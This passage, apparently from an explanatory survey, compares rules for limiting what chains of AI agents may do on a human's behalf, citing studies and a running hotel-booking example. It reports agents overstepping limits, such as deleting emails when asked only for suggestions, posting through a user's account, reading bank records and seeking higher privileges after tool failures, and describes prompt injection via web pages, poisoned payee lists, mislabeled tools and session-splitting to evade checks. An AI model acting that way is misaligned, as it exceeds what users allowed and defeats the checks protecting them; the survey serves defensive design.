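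The proof is short and follows mostly from the definitions. The theorem defines safety as staying within what the original request carried, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the origin should set the limit. It does rule out the broad reading of the caller ceiling as a safe rule, because under that reading the limit depends on what the caller holds, regardless of why the caller is asking. It doesn't rule out the narrow reading, which already refers to the task. Gallo's condition on each handover, $C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i$, is a form of narrowing, and the limit at the origin follows from it.

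### A second limit, on who may continue the task

A few months later, Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, added a limit on which agents may take part. Each step now carries a condition $\rho_i$ on the next handover, which can refer to both the agent handing over and the agent receiving. An agent may make the condition stricter but never looser:

$$\rho_{i+1} \Rightarrow \rho_i .$$

In Gallo's example, Alice at a company called Acme starts a task on the condition that every agent in the chain belongs to the same organization. An agent acting for Bob proposes a change and adds the condition that its approver must act for a different person. An agent acting for Carol can then approve the change, but a second agent acting for Bob can't, even with valid credentials. An approver that withholds evidence of its organization can't either. Limits on privileges couldn't express the requirement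 that the approver act for a different person, because the proposer and approver may hold the same privileges.

Mara might use such a condition to restrict her card details to agents run by companies in her own country. But the condition compares only neighboring agents, so if another agent came between Bob's proposal and the approval, the basic model couldn't check that two different people were involved. Gallo leaves the necessary extension to future work.

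The newer paper also widens the definition of a confused deputy, bringing it into line with the origin ceiling. The July definition covered only cases where the requester lacked the privilege altogether. The new one covers any privilege missing from $C_0$, including those the requester has but held back. Suppose the payment agent still has access to Mara's savings from an earlier job and uses them to upgrade her room. This is a confused deputy only under the new definition, because Mara has the right to spend her savings but never offered them for this trip.

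### A banking agent that can do what nobody above it can

Limiting a subagent to what the human authorized is hardest when the subagent is a specialist with powers that nobody earlier in the chain has. In an example from the technical publisher O'Reilly, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent has access to the bank, as least privilege requires. If a subagent could do only what the people and agents above it can do themselves, the banking agent could never make the transfer. Exempting specialists would allow the transfer, but it would remove the limit from the agents that can do the most damage.

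This difficulty affects the O'Reilly article's own recommendation that a subagent always receive strictly fewer permissions than its parent. If "permissions" means what an agent can do directly, the banking agent breaks this rule, because its parent can't move any money.

Gallo resolves the problem by appealing to "authority to cause", the right to have others do something, whether or not one could do it oneself. The origin context $C_0$ records what the requester has the right to have done, so a specialist may use its own powers to do it.

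For example, suppose company policy entitles heads of department to have the company pay supplier invoices of up to 2,000 euros. Ines, a head of department, has no login for the company's bank account. She asks the bookkeeping agent to pay a 1,200-euro invoice from a printing firm.

1. Her $C_0$ is the right to have this one invoice paid. It lies within her $Priv$, which covers invoices of up to 2,000 euros.
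2. The bookkeeping agent matches the invoice to an order and passes on the same right. It never gets access to the account.
3. The banking agent turns "pay this invoice" into a transfer of 1,200 euros to the printing firm and uses its own bank credential to make it.

The transfer stays under the origin ceiling because Ines was entitled to have it made. The credential is only the means.

Now suppose an intern without that entitlement sends the same invoice. The bank credential still works and the bookkeeping agent is still a legitimate caller, but the intern's $C_0$ can't include the payment. In the O'Reilly version, the bookkeeping agent checks the payer, and the banking agent checks only that the request came from an authorized bookkeeper. If the bookkeeping agent doesn't notice that the request came from an intern, the payment goes through.

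Gallo distinguishes an agent's own housekeeping, legitimate delegation and misuse. The banking agent can do all three with its own authority, so the source of that authority doesn't distinguish them. They differ in whether the target came from the request and whether the requester was entitled to the result.

| What the banking agent does | Did the request choose the target? | Was the requester entitled to have it done? | Result |
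|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an entry in its own log | No | Doesn't matter | Housekeeping, which $C_0$ doesn't limit |
| Pays the invoice for Ines | Yes | Yes | Legitimate delegation |
| Pays the invoice for the intern | Yes | No | Misuse |

The argument now depends on the meaning of "entitled", and security researchers often use "authority" in a different sense. Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, proposed a new word on a mailing list to cover both permission and authority, and the computer scientist Alan Karp replied there with the example of a web server. A visitor has no permission to read the file that contains a home page, but has the authority to see its contents because the server will read the file and show them on request. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, trace the distinction to the thesis of the computer scientist Mark Miller and propose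 formal definitions.

Karp defines authority as whatever someone can in fact cause. By that standard, the Tymshare user had authority to overwrite the billing file, because the user was able to do it. In the same discussion, Miller describes the confused deputy as a case where actual authority exceeds intended authority. Gallo's rule depends on intended authority, so someone has to decide and record what each person is entitled to cause.

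Payments are a favorable case because companies have spending policies and banks have contracts with their customers. If Ines asks an agent to tidy up a shared folder, probably nobody has written down which of her colleagues' files she can authorize it to delete.

Authority to cause counters the objection that an origin ceiling would make specialists useless. But it isn't a reason to prefer the origin ceiling, because it helps the narrow caller ceiling just as much. The bookkeeping agent can hold the right to have the invoice paid and pass that right on.

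### When an agent mistakes a request for its own idea

Because $C_0$ doesn't limit housekeeping, an agent can escape the limit by treating a requested action as its own initiative. Gallo acknowledges that the model governs what happens within a chain but not when an agent may start a new one from its own privileges. An attacker could trick an agent into starting a new chain, and every context in the original chain would still satisfy the rules. For example, the Tymshare compiler would satisfy them if the system classed overwriting the billing file as housekeeping.

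Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority then failed, as it should. But the repair depended on the compiler making this classification correctly each time, and Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

A language model is less reliable at identifying the purpose of its own actions than a compiler with two fixed jobs. Surapani and colleagues propose eight questions for reviewing agent systems, one of which is whether any operation's authorization depends on the model's output being truthful about its intent. They say this is one of two questions that most deployments can't currently answer satisfactorily.

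Gallo's later paper sets out what would close the gap. The first requirement is complete mediation, which means that no action reaches a protected resource without passing the check. The other is causal attribution, which means that the system counts every action a request causes as part of that request's chain. If both hold, then for any request $q$ and any action $(o, r)$,

$$q \text{ causes } (o, r) \ \Rightarrow\ (o, r) \in C_0(q) .$$

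Attribution places the action in $q$'s chain, and mediation ensures that the check accepted it in that chain. The check accepts only actions within $C_0(q)$, so the action is within $C_0(q)$.

Causal attribution is harder than complete mediation, which is a familiar engineering task but not an easy one. A system can observe one agent handing a task to another, but agents can also be influenced through stored information. Say a fraudster writes to the bookkeeping agent that the printing firm has new bank details. The banking agent updates its list of payees, which looks routine, and a week later a scheduled job pays the firm's next invoice into the fraudster's account. The fraudster's message caused the loss, but no handover connects the two. Gallo names memory, queues, databases and timers among the places where attribution can fail, and says that PIC-X, an open-source implementation of the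 model, doesn't provide causal attribution by itself.

One defense is to let only an independent gate open new chains. This stops an agent from declaring a new origin itself, but a request can still lead the agent to ask the gate to open a new chain. Another defense is to forbid agents to remember anything between requests, which would work better but would leave the banking agent without a list of payees.

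Hardy preferred to give the compiler direct authority over only its statistics file, not the whole directory. An agent that mislabels a request as housekeeping can then damage only what its housekeeping authority covers. Under the same rule, the banking agent may write to its log on its own initiative, but every transfer and every change to the payee list needs a grant from someone entitled to give it. The agent still holds a powerful bank credential, but the system around it blocks any use of that credential without such a grant.

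Limiting a subagent to its caller's authority leaves the same gap, because when an agent acts on its own initiative, that action has no caller whose authority could limit it.

### Translating a limit between systems

Mara's request is about hotels, the travel site's system is about reservations, and the bank's system is about card payments. Gallo handles this with a translation $T_i$ at each handover, which converts the previous step's context into the next system's terms. The narrowing condition becomes

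$$C_{i+1} \subseteq T_i(C_i) .$$

Now $C_n \subseteq C_0$ no longer makes sense as it stands, because the two sets may use different vocabularies. For a chain with two handovers, $C_1 \subseteq T_0(C_0)$ and $C_2 \subseteq T_1(C_1)$. If a translation never turns a larger set into a smaller one, these combine into

$$C_2 \subseteq T_1(T_0(C_0)) .$$

What Mara authorized is translated twice before it limits the last agent, and one lax translation can defeat the limit. Suppose the bank offers outside agents only two settings, "view account" and "make payments". The travel site's "pay for a hotel up to 400 euros" then becomes "make payments", and buying a motorbike passes every check. Gallo calls this a policy error and not a failure of the model, which is logically correct but doesn't protect Mara.

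Organizations are slow to agree on vocabulary even when they want to. Karp and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency spent considerable time on a common set of attributes for controlling access within the Department of Defense. The participants settled on 13, most of them basic identity details such as names and email addresses. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, consider it impractical for a company to understand the policies of another with which it has no direct relationship. They compare this to requiring the caller of a software function to know the inputs of every function further down the call chain.

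Gallo's translations avoid part of this problem because each one is only between neighboring systems. The bank has to understand the travel site's terms but not those of Mara's phone. The caller ceiling needs translations at the same boundaries, so lax translations weaken it too.

An origin ceiling can work better if the original limit accompanies the translated one and is stated in terms that need little translation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes grants with suitable fields, such as value limits and an expiry time. A bank that has no category for hotels can still enforce "400 euros, until Friday". That wouldn't ensure a quiet room, but it would prevent most motorbike purchases.

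When no exact translation exists, a stricter one is usually safer, because people notice a refused payment sooner than they notice a translation that is too permissive.

### Tasks that need authority from more than one person

Some tasks legitimately combine authority from several sources. In an example from Karp and colleagues, Alice asks Bob's service to back up her data, and Bob's service relies on Carol's copying service. Carol's service needs permission to read Alice's data and to write the copy to storage. Alice can give permission to read her data, but not to write to the storage if it belongs to someone else.

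Bucci and colleagues raise this as a problem for continuity rules in general. Fixing the permissions at the start of a task prevents agents from accidentally combining things that should stay apart, but a system also has to let people combine things on purpose. They suggest a little friction is useful because it makes mistakes less likely.

Authority to cause solves some of these cases. If Alice's contract with Bob entitles her to a backup, it presumably entitles her to have his storage hold the copy. But authority to cause doesn't cover the travel company's 100-euro grant toward Mara's booking, which gives the payment a second origin. Gallo's model doesn't yet include a rule for this. Gallo mentions one cautious option, allowing only what both origins permit, but that would block the payment because neither Mara nor the company can authorize the use of the other's money. A workable rule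 would have to let each grant cover its own share of the bill.

### When the caller has allowed less

If the origin ceiling is the only limit, a subagent can exceed a lower limit set by its caller, such as the planner's 250 euros. Callers also narrow authority for security. Suppose the planner has a research subagent compare hotel websites and gives it no power to spend, because attackers can easily hide instructions to agents in web pages. Under the origin ceiling alone, the subagent could follow such an instruction and book a 399-euro room at the hotel that planted it, since Mara authorized up to 400 euros for a hotel.

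Gallo gives an example in which the origin does stop this type of attack. An agent must summarize a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files, and the deletion is invalid because $C_0$ includes only the summary. This works because summarizing never requires deleting anything. Mara's task requires a payment, so her $C_0$ can't protect her from an agent that makes the wrong one.

A defender of the origin ceiling could reply that Mara put the planner in charge, so she authorized spending only as the planner directs, and a payment above the planner's limit exceeds her authorization too. This is a reasonable interpretation of her request, but it brings back the caller ceiling, because a subagent must then check what its caller allowed to know what Mara authorized.

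Proof-of-Continuity builds the caller's limit into the rule. An action at the last step is authorized only if it lies in every context along the chain, and since each context contains the next,

$$C_0 \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n = C_n .$$

Once an agent has dropped some authority, no later agent in that chain can get it back. If the planner authorizes the payment agent to spend 250 euros, the payment agent can't spend 300. If the planner gives the research subagent no spending power, a malicious web page can't restore that power. The model is therefore stricter than the origin ceiling alone.

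That strictness is a drawback when the planner mistakenly sets the limit too low. The booking agent then has to ask the planner for a new handover, and if the planner has already shut down, Mara has to make a new request.

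## Rules that apply both limits

Proof-of-Continuity is one of several designs that apply both limits. A subagent must stay within what the human authorized and also within what its caller holds for the task, a rule called the combined ceiling:

$$X_i \subseteq A_0 \cap G_{i-1} .$$

In a May 2026 paper on authorization propagation, Tallam treats the human's authorization as "necessary but not sufficient" for access further down the chain, so a system may refuse a subagent something it allowed the caller. Tallam also rejects relying only on each agent's own service identity, because the agent may be unable to finish the job. Surapani and colleagues find that several early proposals converge on limits that shrink at each step, but they call this a shared design intuition, not a settled consensus.

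When every agent narrows, $G_{i-1}$ already lies inside $A_0$, and the combined ceiling is just the narrow caller ceiling. The extra limit matters only after some agent has passed on more than it received. A stricter version also counts every grant in between:

$$X_i \subseteq A_0 \cap G_1 \cap \dots \cap G_{i-1} .$$

Suppose the planner grants the booking agent 250 euros, the booking agent wrongly grants the payment agent 350, and the payment agent calls a fourth agent to charge the card. Checking only Mara's limit and the direct caller's limit would allow a charge of 350 euros, while checking every grant in the chain would allow only 250.

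### Mara's four cases again

The figures are again the most, in euros, that the payment agent may pay.

| Case | Caller ceiling, narrow reading | Origin ceiling | Combined ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent passes on the limit faithfully | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The planner passes on only 250 | 250 | 400 | 250 |
| The booking agent also has a company account good for 5,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
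| The planner misreports the limit as 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 400 |

The combined ceiling applies the planner's 250 euros but not its 4,000. It also protects the company account, even if "what the caller holds" is read broadly, because Mara never authorized a payment from it. The narrow reading still matters, because if the booking agent had kept Mara's card details from an earlier job, the broad reading would let the payment agent spend 400 euros of her money when the planner had allowed only 250.

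In each row, the combined ceiling gives the same figure as at least one single rule. It differs from both when each limit excludes something the other allows. Suppose the planner asks for refundable rooms only, but misreports the price limit as 4,000 euros. The caller ceiling allows a refundable room at 4,000 euros, and the origin ceiling allows a nonrefundable one at 400. The combined ceiling allows only a refundable room at 400 euros or less.

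### Bounded Agents: overlapping scopes and shrinking budgets

In symbols, the overlap rule in *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) is

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i) .$$

A scope lists the resources an agent may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions that are forbidden within one session. The operator $\sqcap$ combines two scopes, keeping only the resources, actions and data classes that both contain, but keeping every combination that either forbids. A subagent therefore inherits every prohibition on its caller.

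Six budgets also apply to the chain: depth of delegation, total potential damage, irreversible effects, sensitivity of data, combinations across domains, and computing cost. Their limits can be lowered but not raised, and whatever the chain has already used counts against each subagent's budget. If a session allows two irreversible actions and the booking agent has taken one, its subagents have one left between them.

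An agent's role limits it only loosely. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that organizations grant permissions by role, and roles change slowly while tasks change hourly, so agents hold far more access than their current work requires. *Bounded Agents* therefore adds a declaration of intent. Whoever starts the session states which resources and actions the task involves and what it must not touch. The system compares every action with that statement, so each decision takes the human's purpose into account directly instead of relying on what earlier agents passed on.

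The chain rules passed all 99 scripted scenarios, which covered chains of two to eight steps. A separate test simulated a compromised model by inserting an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Attacks that send data or money out had succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time across four domains, and their success rate fell to zero. The rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive attacks and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for attacks that altered things such as calendars.

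Most of that improvement came from the forbidden combinations and the intent check, so it is little evidence of whether overlapping scopes along a chain are useful in practice. Overlap also can't stop a harmful action that every scope allows. On another benchmark, 60.4 percent of the attacks that did direct harm still succeeded, mostly through a single permitted action. An example would be paying 399 euros to a hotel that planted instructions on its website.

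The security measures also reduced the share of user tasks that the agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a human who could approve high-impact actions.

### Agent-ZTA: limits that tighten during a task

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, a model published in November, begin with the overlap of every grant on the path from the human to the acting agent. If $C_{u,v}$ is what $u$ delegated to $v$, and the path $\pi$ runs through $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_k$, then the last agent's authority satisfies

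$$D^\pi \subseteq \bigcap_{j=1}^{k} C_{v_{j-1},v_j} .$$

Khan and Syed treat this as established and add a distinction between $D^\pi$, the most the agent could ever do on this path, and $E^\pi(t)$, what it may do at time $t$. They require $E^\pi(t) \subseteq D^\pi$, so changing conditions can reduce the agent's authority or restore some of it, but never raise it above the original limit.

In their example, a user's task passes through agents A and B to agent C, which may read and write a protected resource. A monitor then reports that A's security has degraded. The system now refuses C's writes but still allows its reads, even though C's credentials are still valid and its grant hasn't changed. Under a static combined ceiling, C could keep writing on instructions from a compromised agent two steps above it.

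Warnings can also travel upward. If C reads a malicious document, the system reassesses what B may do on that branch of the work and can limit the branch to a few safe operations. Unrelated branches continue as before.

Khan and Syed ran no experiment. They state five properties and work through examples, all of which follow from the definitions, and leave comparison with simpler systems to future work. Their model also depends on an outside monitor to detect problems.

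### Stack inspection and what it forgets

Java and Microsoft's .NET applied a similar rule, called stack inspection, to ordinary programs long before AI agents. When one piece of code calls another, the system adds the call to a list of unfinished calls, known as the stack. It allows a sensitive operation only if every piece of code on the stack has permission for it. An untrusted program therefore can't delete a password file by calling a trusted library, unless trusted code makes an explicit exception.

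*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) proposed a replacement for stack inspection because the stack doesn't record code that has finished. In one example, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file. The plug-in returns the name of the password file, and the program deletes that file. By then the plug-in is no longer on the stack, so stack inspection doesn't check whether it had permission to delete files.

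The combined ceiling also ignores the limits of agents that influence an action but aren't on its delegation path. Suppose the planner's research subagent, which has no power to spend, is deceived by a malicious web page, recommends the hotel behind it, and finishes. When the payment agent pays, the path runs from Mara through the planner and the booking agent, and every grant on it allows the payment. The ceiling doesn't account for the research subagent's lack of spending power, even though that subagent chose the hotel.

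Under Abadi and Fournet's history-based access control, the program's current rights $R$ shrink whenever a piece of code $c$ runs, and they stay reduced after it returns:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} \cap \text{static}(c) ,$$

where $\text{static}(c)$ is the fixed set of rights assigned to that code. The plug-in's lack of permission now blocks the deletion. But harmless code reduces the rights too. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007), in *Beyond Stack Inspection*, give the example of a program that calls an unprivileged component just to print "The program has started" and then can't write to its own file. If it writes the file first and prints the message afterward, it works. A strict version of this rule would stop Mara's planner from having anything paid for once it had used a research subagent.

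Abadi and Fournet provide two ways to regain rights. "Grant" is for trusted code that a less trusted caller has invoked. The code checks the situation and then temporarily raises its own rights. "Accept" is for code that has called something less trusted. The code checks the result and then restores at most the rights it had before. A planner could use Accept to confirm that the recommended hotel is real and suits Mara before having it booked. The planner might still be fooled, but auditors would have a definite place to look.

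Pistoia and colleagues instead count only the code that influenced an operation, by labeling each value with the permissions of the code that produced it. This is harder with language models, because anything in a model's context window, including a subagent's report, may affect the result. Agent-ZTA is less demanding and cuts rights only after a monitor reports a problem. That would allow most of Mara's bookings, but also any attack the monitor missed.

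### Why Java gave up on the rule

Java no longer enforces stack inspection. Its Security Manager did so by checking all the running code that had led to an operation before approving it, so an application that used a library needed the library's permissions as well as its own. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire the Security Manager, calls this "viral growth of permissions" and says that developers often responded by granting every permission.

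Libraries could avoid the problem by asserting their own permissions, but this took a lot of work. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 486*, more than 1,200 methods in Java's libraries had to do it. Even getting the current time could require it, because the library had to read a time-zone file that the application might not have permission to open. Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager (Oracle, *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*).

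Stack inspection wasn't the only reason. The Security Manager was also slow and off by default, and the downloaded web programs it was built to contain had disappeared. Agent designers can avoid some of the trouble by defining each limit as what a caller may cause to happen, so that callers don't need a specialist's own permissions. But the developers' reaction suggests that if combining the limits blocks too much legitimate work, the people who configure them may set every limit to the maximum.

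### Limits with nothing in common

Without a translation between the travel site's reservations and the bank's card payments, the two limits may not overlap, in which case the bank refuses every booking.

Abadi and Fournet describe such a mismatch between .NET and Windows NT. Both controlled access to files, but there was no obvious mapping between their permissions. In practice, .NET did its own checks and then called Windows with all its privileges, so anyone who passed .NET's checks could usually pass Windows's too.

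A shared list of action types solves this only if someone assigns every tool the correct type. In one of the *Bounded Agents* tests, two data-export tools had the label "write", so attacks that used them got past a rule against reading data and then sending it outside. With the correct labels, the rule would have blocked those attacks.

Redefining a term can also change what a limit allows, even if nobody edits the limit. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement. Six only reclassified a data field, without changing the policy's text. All six changed what the system authorized, and an automatic check for policy changes passed them all. Similarly, an agent that could reclassify motorbikes as accommodation could get around Mara's limit without changing the 400. Lee and Lee therefore want a human to approve changes of classification as well as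 changes to the policy.

### Cautious agents can starve a task

Under the combined ceiling, only errors that lower the limit accumulate. If an agent mistakenly raises Mara's limit, the original 400 euros still applies, but if it mistakenly lowers the limit, every later agent must keep to the lower figure.

*Bounded Agents* suggests cutting the ceiling on potential damage to 70 percent of its previous value at each step by default. Applied to money, that would reduce Mara's 400 euros to 280 after one step, 196 after two and 137 after three, even if no agent made a mistake. The falling depth limit in *DelegateGuard* ends a chain even if the budget is never cut.

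*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured over-restriction in a related design. The system grants a permission only if the agent's department may have it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no company rule forbids the combination. On 100 test tasks from an invented company, a small specialized classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11 percent. Neither classifier met the standard Noyan had set in advance for real use, which required, among other things, a rate below 10 percent.

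The restrictions removed a lot of unnecessary access. The department limit alone removed 27.9 percent of the access an agent could have had, weighted by risk, and adding the specialized classifier raised this to 84.4 percent. Both figures include permissions that the system removed by mistake. The company rules did worse. When the test bypassed the classifier, they cut three departments' access by 11.5 to 13.6 percent but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks.

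Noyan tested single agents, and a chain of agents could make the problem worse. If each of three handovers independently left 11 percent of tasks without something they needed, about 30 percent of tasks would be affected overall. At 21 percent per handover, about half would be. These figures are only illustrations, because a task that is hard to interpret at one handover will probably be hard to interpret at the next.

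Agents may also react badly to being blocked. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study of eleven models, found that tool failures made agents substantially more likely to pick tools with more privilege than they needed. A refused payment is a different kind of failure, but it could have the same effect. The system around the agent therefore has to enforce the ceiling, because an agent that has been denied resources can't be relied on to judge its own limits.

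### Going back for more authority

A subagent that needs to exceed its limit can sometimes get approval from the calling agent instead of the human. If the only decent room costs 300 euros, the planner can raise the 250-euro limit it set, but only Mara can authorize a room that costs 450.

Mara's agreement to a higher limit isn't enough by itself, because the planner's old limit still applies. If she raises her limit to 600 but the booking agent's grant stays at 250, the payment agent can still spend only 250. The planner and every agent after it have to pass on the increase.

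*Bounded Agents* makes this harder because it does not let scope widen within a session, so a wider scope would require a new session. But its record of past actions also restarts with each session, and its tests confirm that an attacker can get around a ban on a combination of actions by splitting them across two sessions. Returning to the human for a wider scope could therefore weaken that ban, unless the system carries the record over.

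*Bounded Agents* describes another permission system for agents, Progent, which applies a narrower policy automatically but waits for explicit approval before applying a wider one. *Bounded Agents* has its own approval step for high-impact actions, using a token that works once, for one exact action in one session. Such a token could solve the problem of the planner that reports Mara's consent to 600 euros, because the payment agent could check the token instead of relying on the planner's report. It would also prevent the planner from reusing her consent for a different hotel.

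Approvals take up people's time, and too many can make delegating a task no easier than doing it yourself. Tallam reports that under AITH, a delegation protocol, agents carried out 79.5 percent of actions on their own, referred 6.1 percent to a human and had 14.4 percent blocked. At the same rates, if Mara's trip involved 200 actions, her agents would refer about 12 to her and have about 29 blocked.

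### When the human's limit is missing

If the subagent can see both limits, the combined ceiling settles the dispute. The lower amount applies, along with every exclusion from either side. The ceiling doesn't help a payment agent that has seen only the figure "4,000". Surapani and colleagues describe how this can happen. An agent summarizes the task and passes on part of it, and a later agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

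The designer then has to choose between refusing the action and relying on the caller's limit alone. Agent-ZTA refuses if it can't verify the delegation path or if a security record it needs is missing or out of date. Khan and Syed acknowledge that this can make the system less available. *Bounded Agents* also refuses when authority is missing, ambiguous or unverifiable. But if nobody has declared the session's intent, it skips the intent check and relies on its other checks. An agent can then take any action its inherited scope allows, even one that doesn't serve the human's purpose.

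Tallam gives practical evidence for refusing. On a business AI platform, a gateway was supposed to restrict each session to one workspace. When it failed to connect the session to the workspace, it silently gave the user wider access. In a related fault, the platform reported that a user had entered a workspace even though the restriction had never taken effect. No attacker was involved in either case, and the engineers fixed both by making the request fail. Relying on the caller's limit alone carries the same risk, because it may be much wider than the missing one.

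But if the bank refused every request that arrived without proof of Mara's limit, it would turn away most legitimate bookings until phones, travel sites and banks could exchange such proof. The sensible default depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A subagent can search for hotels on its caller's authority alone, because an unnecessary search does little harm. For a large nonrefundable payment, the payment agent should refuse until it has evidence of what Mara authorized. For everything in between, someone still has to decide whether the caller's authority is enough.

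## Which limit follows the human's consent

The origin ceiling and the combined ceiling both depend on $A_0$, what the human authorized for this task. Somebody usually has to infer $A_0$ from a sentence or two, and philosophers disagree about what would make the answer correct.

### Three accounts of what a person has agreed to

*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) defines the scope of a person's consent as the range of actions it permits. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of an owner who lets a friend stay in a summer home while the owner is away. It's less clear whether the friend may also bring a partner or a dog.

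On the intention account, the friend may bring the dog if the owner intended to permit it. Consent matters because it gives people control over their boundaries, and that control is easiest to exercise if they only have to make up their minds. Alexander, Hurd and Westen hold in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that consent is simply an attitude, and that it changes what others may do even if nobody communicates it.

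The communication account also requires the friend to understand correctly that the owner means to permit the dog. Otherwise the friend isn't acting because of the permission, and the owner doesn't really control what the friend does. (There is an intermediate view, which Dougherty, in *On Wrongs and Crimes*, attributes to the philosopher Victor Tadros: the owner must try to communicate, but the friend needn't understand.)

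Dougherty defends an evidential account. The evidence available to the friend must sufficiently support the interpretation that the owner meant to permit the dog. The evidence the friend would have after any checking they ought to do must also sufficiently support it. Conventions and past dealings can count only if both sides must reasonably accept that they bear on what the owner meant. The argument for this account is that people use consent to justify their conduct to the person who gave it. An AI agent may not be able to owe anyone a justification, but the company running it can.

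To compare the accounts, assume that Mara has consented to something and hasn't withdrawn her consent. Let $I$ be the actions she intended to permit, $U$ the actions the planner took her to permit, and $E$ the actions that the evidence supports both before and after any checking the planner ought to do. Then

$$A_0 = I \ \text{(intention)}, \qquad A_0 = I \cap U \ \text{(communication)}, \qquad A_0 = E \ \text{(evidence)}.$$

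These give different origin ceilings for the same request:

| What the planner books | Intention | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel from a chain that Mara silently meant to rule out | Not permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Breakfast, which she meant by "the usual" (the planner missed this, but her past bookings make it clear) | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |
| A taxi that she had silently decided to allow | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |

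The hotel chain resembles Dougherty's main objection to relying on intentions. In Woodard's version, a property owner tells a friend "Please, bring your dog!", believing the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. Intuitively, the friend may bring the Labrador even if the owner privately meant to exclude Labradors. Woodard doubts that such examples settle the matter, because a defender of the intention account can reply that the friend lacked consent but isn't to blame for acting as if the owner had given it.

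A more practical problem with basing an origin ceiling on the intention account is that no agent can observe Mara's intentions directly. The communication account fits a chain awkwardly because Mara communicated only with the planner. Any permission the payment agent has must come through the planner, so $I \cap U$ already works rather like a combined ceiling, covering only what Mara meant and the planner understood.

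On the evidential account, the scope of consent can differ between agents because each has different evidence. A payment agent that has seen only "4,000" probably has a duty to check before making a payment that large, and checking would reveal the 400, so the difference is less dangerous than it looks. Mara also has no reason to accept a garbled message between two agents as evidence of what she meant.

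Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty merges what a person agreed to with how careful others must be about it. Ichikawa imagines someone asking to have friends over in his back yard. He says yes, but a passing train drowns out the answer. On Dougherty's principle, the visit is outside the scope of his consent because the evidence is too weak. Ichikawa thinks he did consent, and that the visitor has a separate duty to make sure. Dougherty's principle also lets the scope of a person's consent grow while that person does nothing. If a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, the doctor could bring a biopsy within the scope of that consent just by learning more about how the patient speaks.

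Ichikawa's separation is more convenient for system design because it lets a system keep one $A_0$, estimated from the best evidence of what Mara's words meant, and add a rule about how sure an agent must be before it acts. If $A_0$ changed whenever an agent looked something up, two agents in one chain could have different origin ceilings and both be right.

Woodard also objects that Dougherty's principle is hard to apply because people will disagree about which interpretations are reasonable. But courts already use a similar test. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, reproduces it from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. An agent may take the actions that the principal's words and conduct indicate, and any that are "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone asked to drive a package across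 the country may buy gasoline but not a gaming system. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person would read the words in context. Under this rule, a planner that knows Mara dislikes a hotel chain can't book a room there, even if she forgot to mention the chain in her instructions.

### Consent to a result, to the means and to other agents

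A person can want a result without agreeing to everything an agent might do to get it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotions. Emily loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. In another example, a user lets an agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts there through the user's account.

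An agent may also read private data as a means to the user's goal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day that included a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them, including reading the user's bank activity to help with the trip budget. A request for help with a trip doesn't obviously authorize the agent to read bank records, even if doing so might well produce a better budget.

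A permitted action sometimes carries an unwanted commitment. In an exercise in Open Casebook, the photographer Pat authorizes Anne to endorse and deposit checks, and Anne understands that she may not make other agreements on Pat's behalf. A line on the back of one check states that endorsing it releases all claims against the payer. Since authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands, Anne seems to have no authority to release the claims, even though she may endorse checks. Similarly, Mara's consent to a 380-euro room doesn't cover a paid loyalty program hidden in the booking terms.

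Whether the human has consented to further delegation is a separate question. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so. A properly appointed subagent acts for both the appointing agent and the original principal. These rules concern legal agents, but they're a useful model for AI subagents because they give both the calling agent and the originating human a claim on the subagent.

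Mara has never heard of the payment agent, so she can't have formed an intention about it in particular. But she asked for a hotel, which has to be paid for. If travel services ordinarily pass payments to a bank, her request is evidence that she agrees to that. It is weaker evidence that she agrees to have her passport sent to an unknown company's agent, even if that agent would find her a cheaper room.

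She could also state what delegation she accepts. The types of delegation in *Overlaying Governance* give her several ways to do it:

| Type | What Mara might say to the planner | Effect on the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | "Act as if you were me, and let others do the same" | It may do anything Mara has the right to do |
| Scoped | "Other agents may help, but only with this hotel" | It may pay for the hotel and nothing else |
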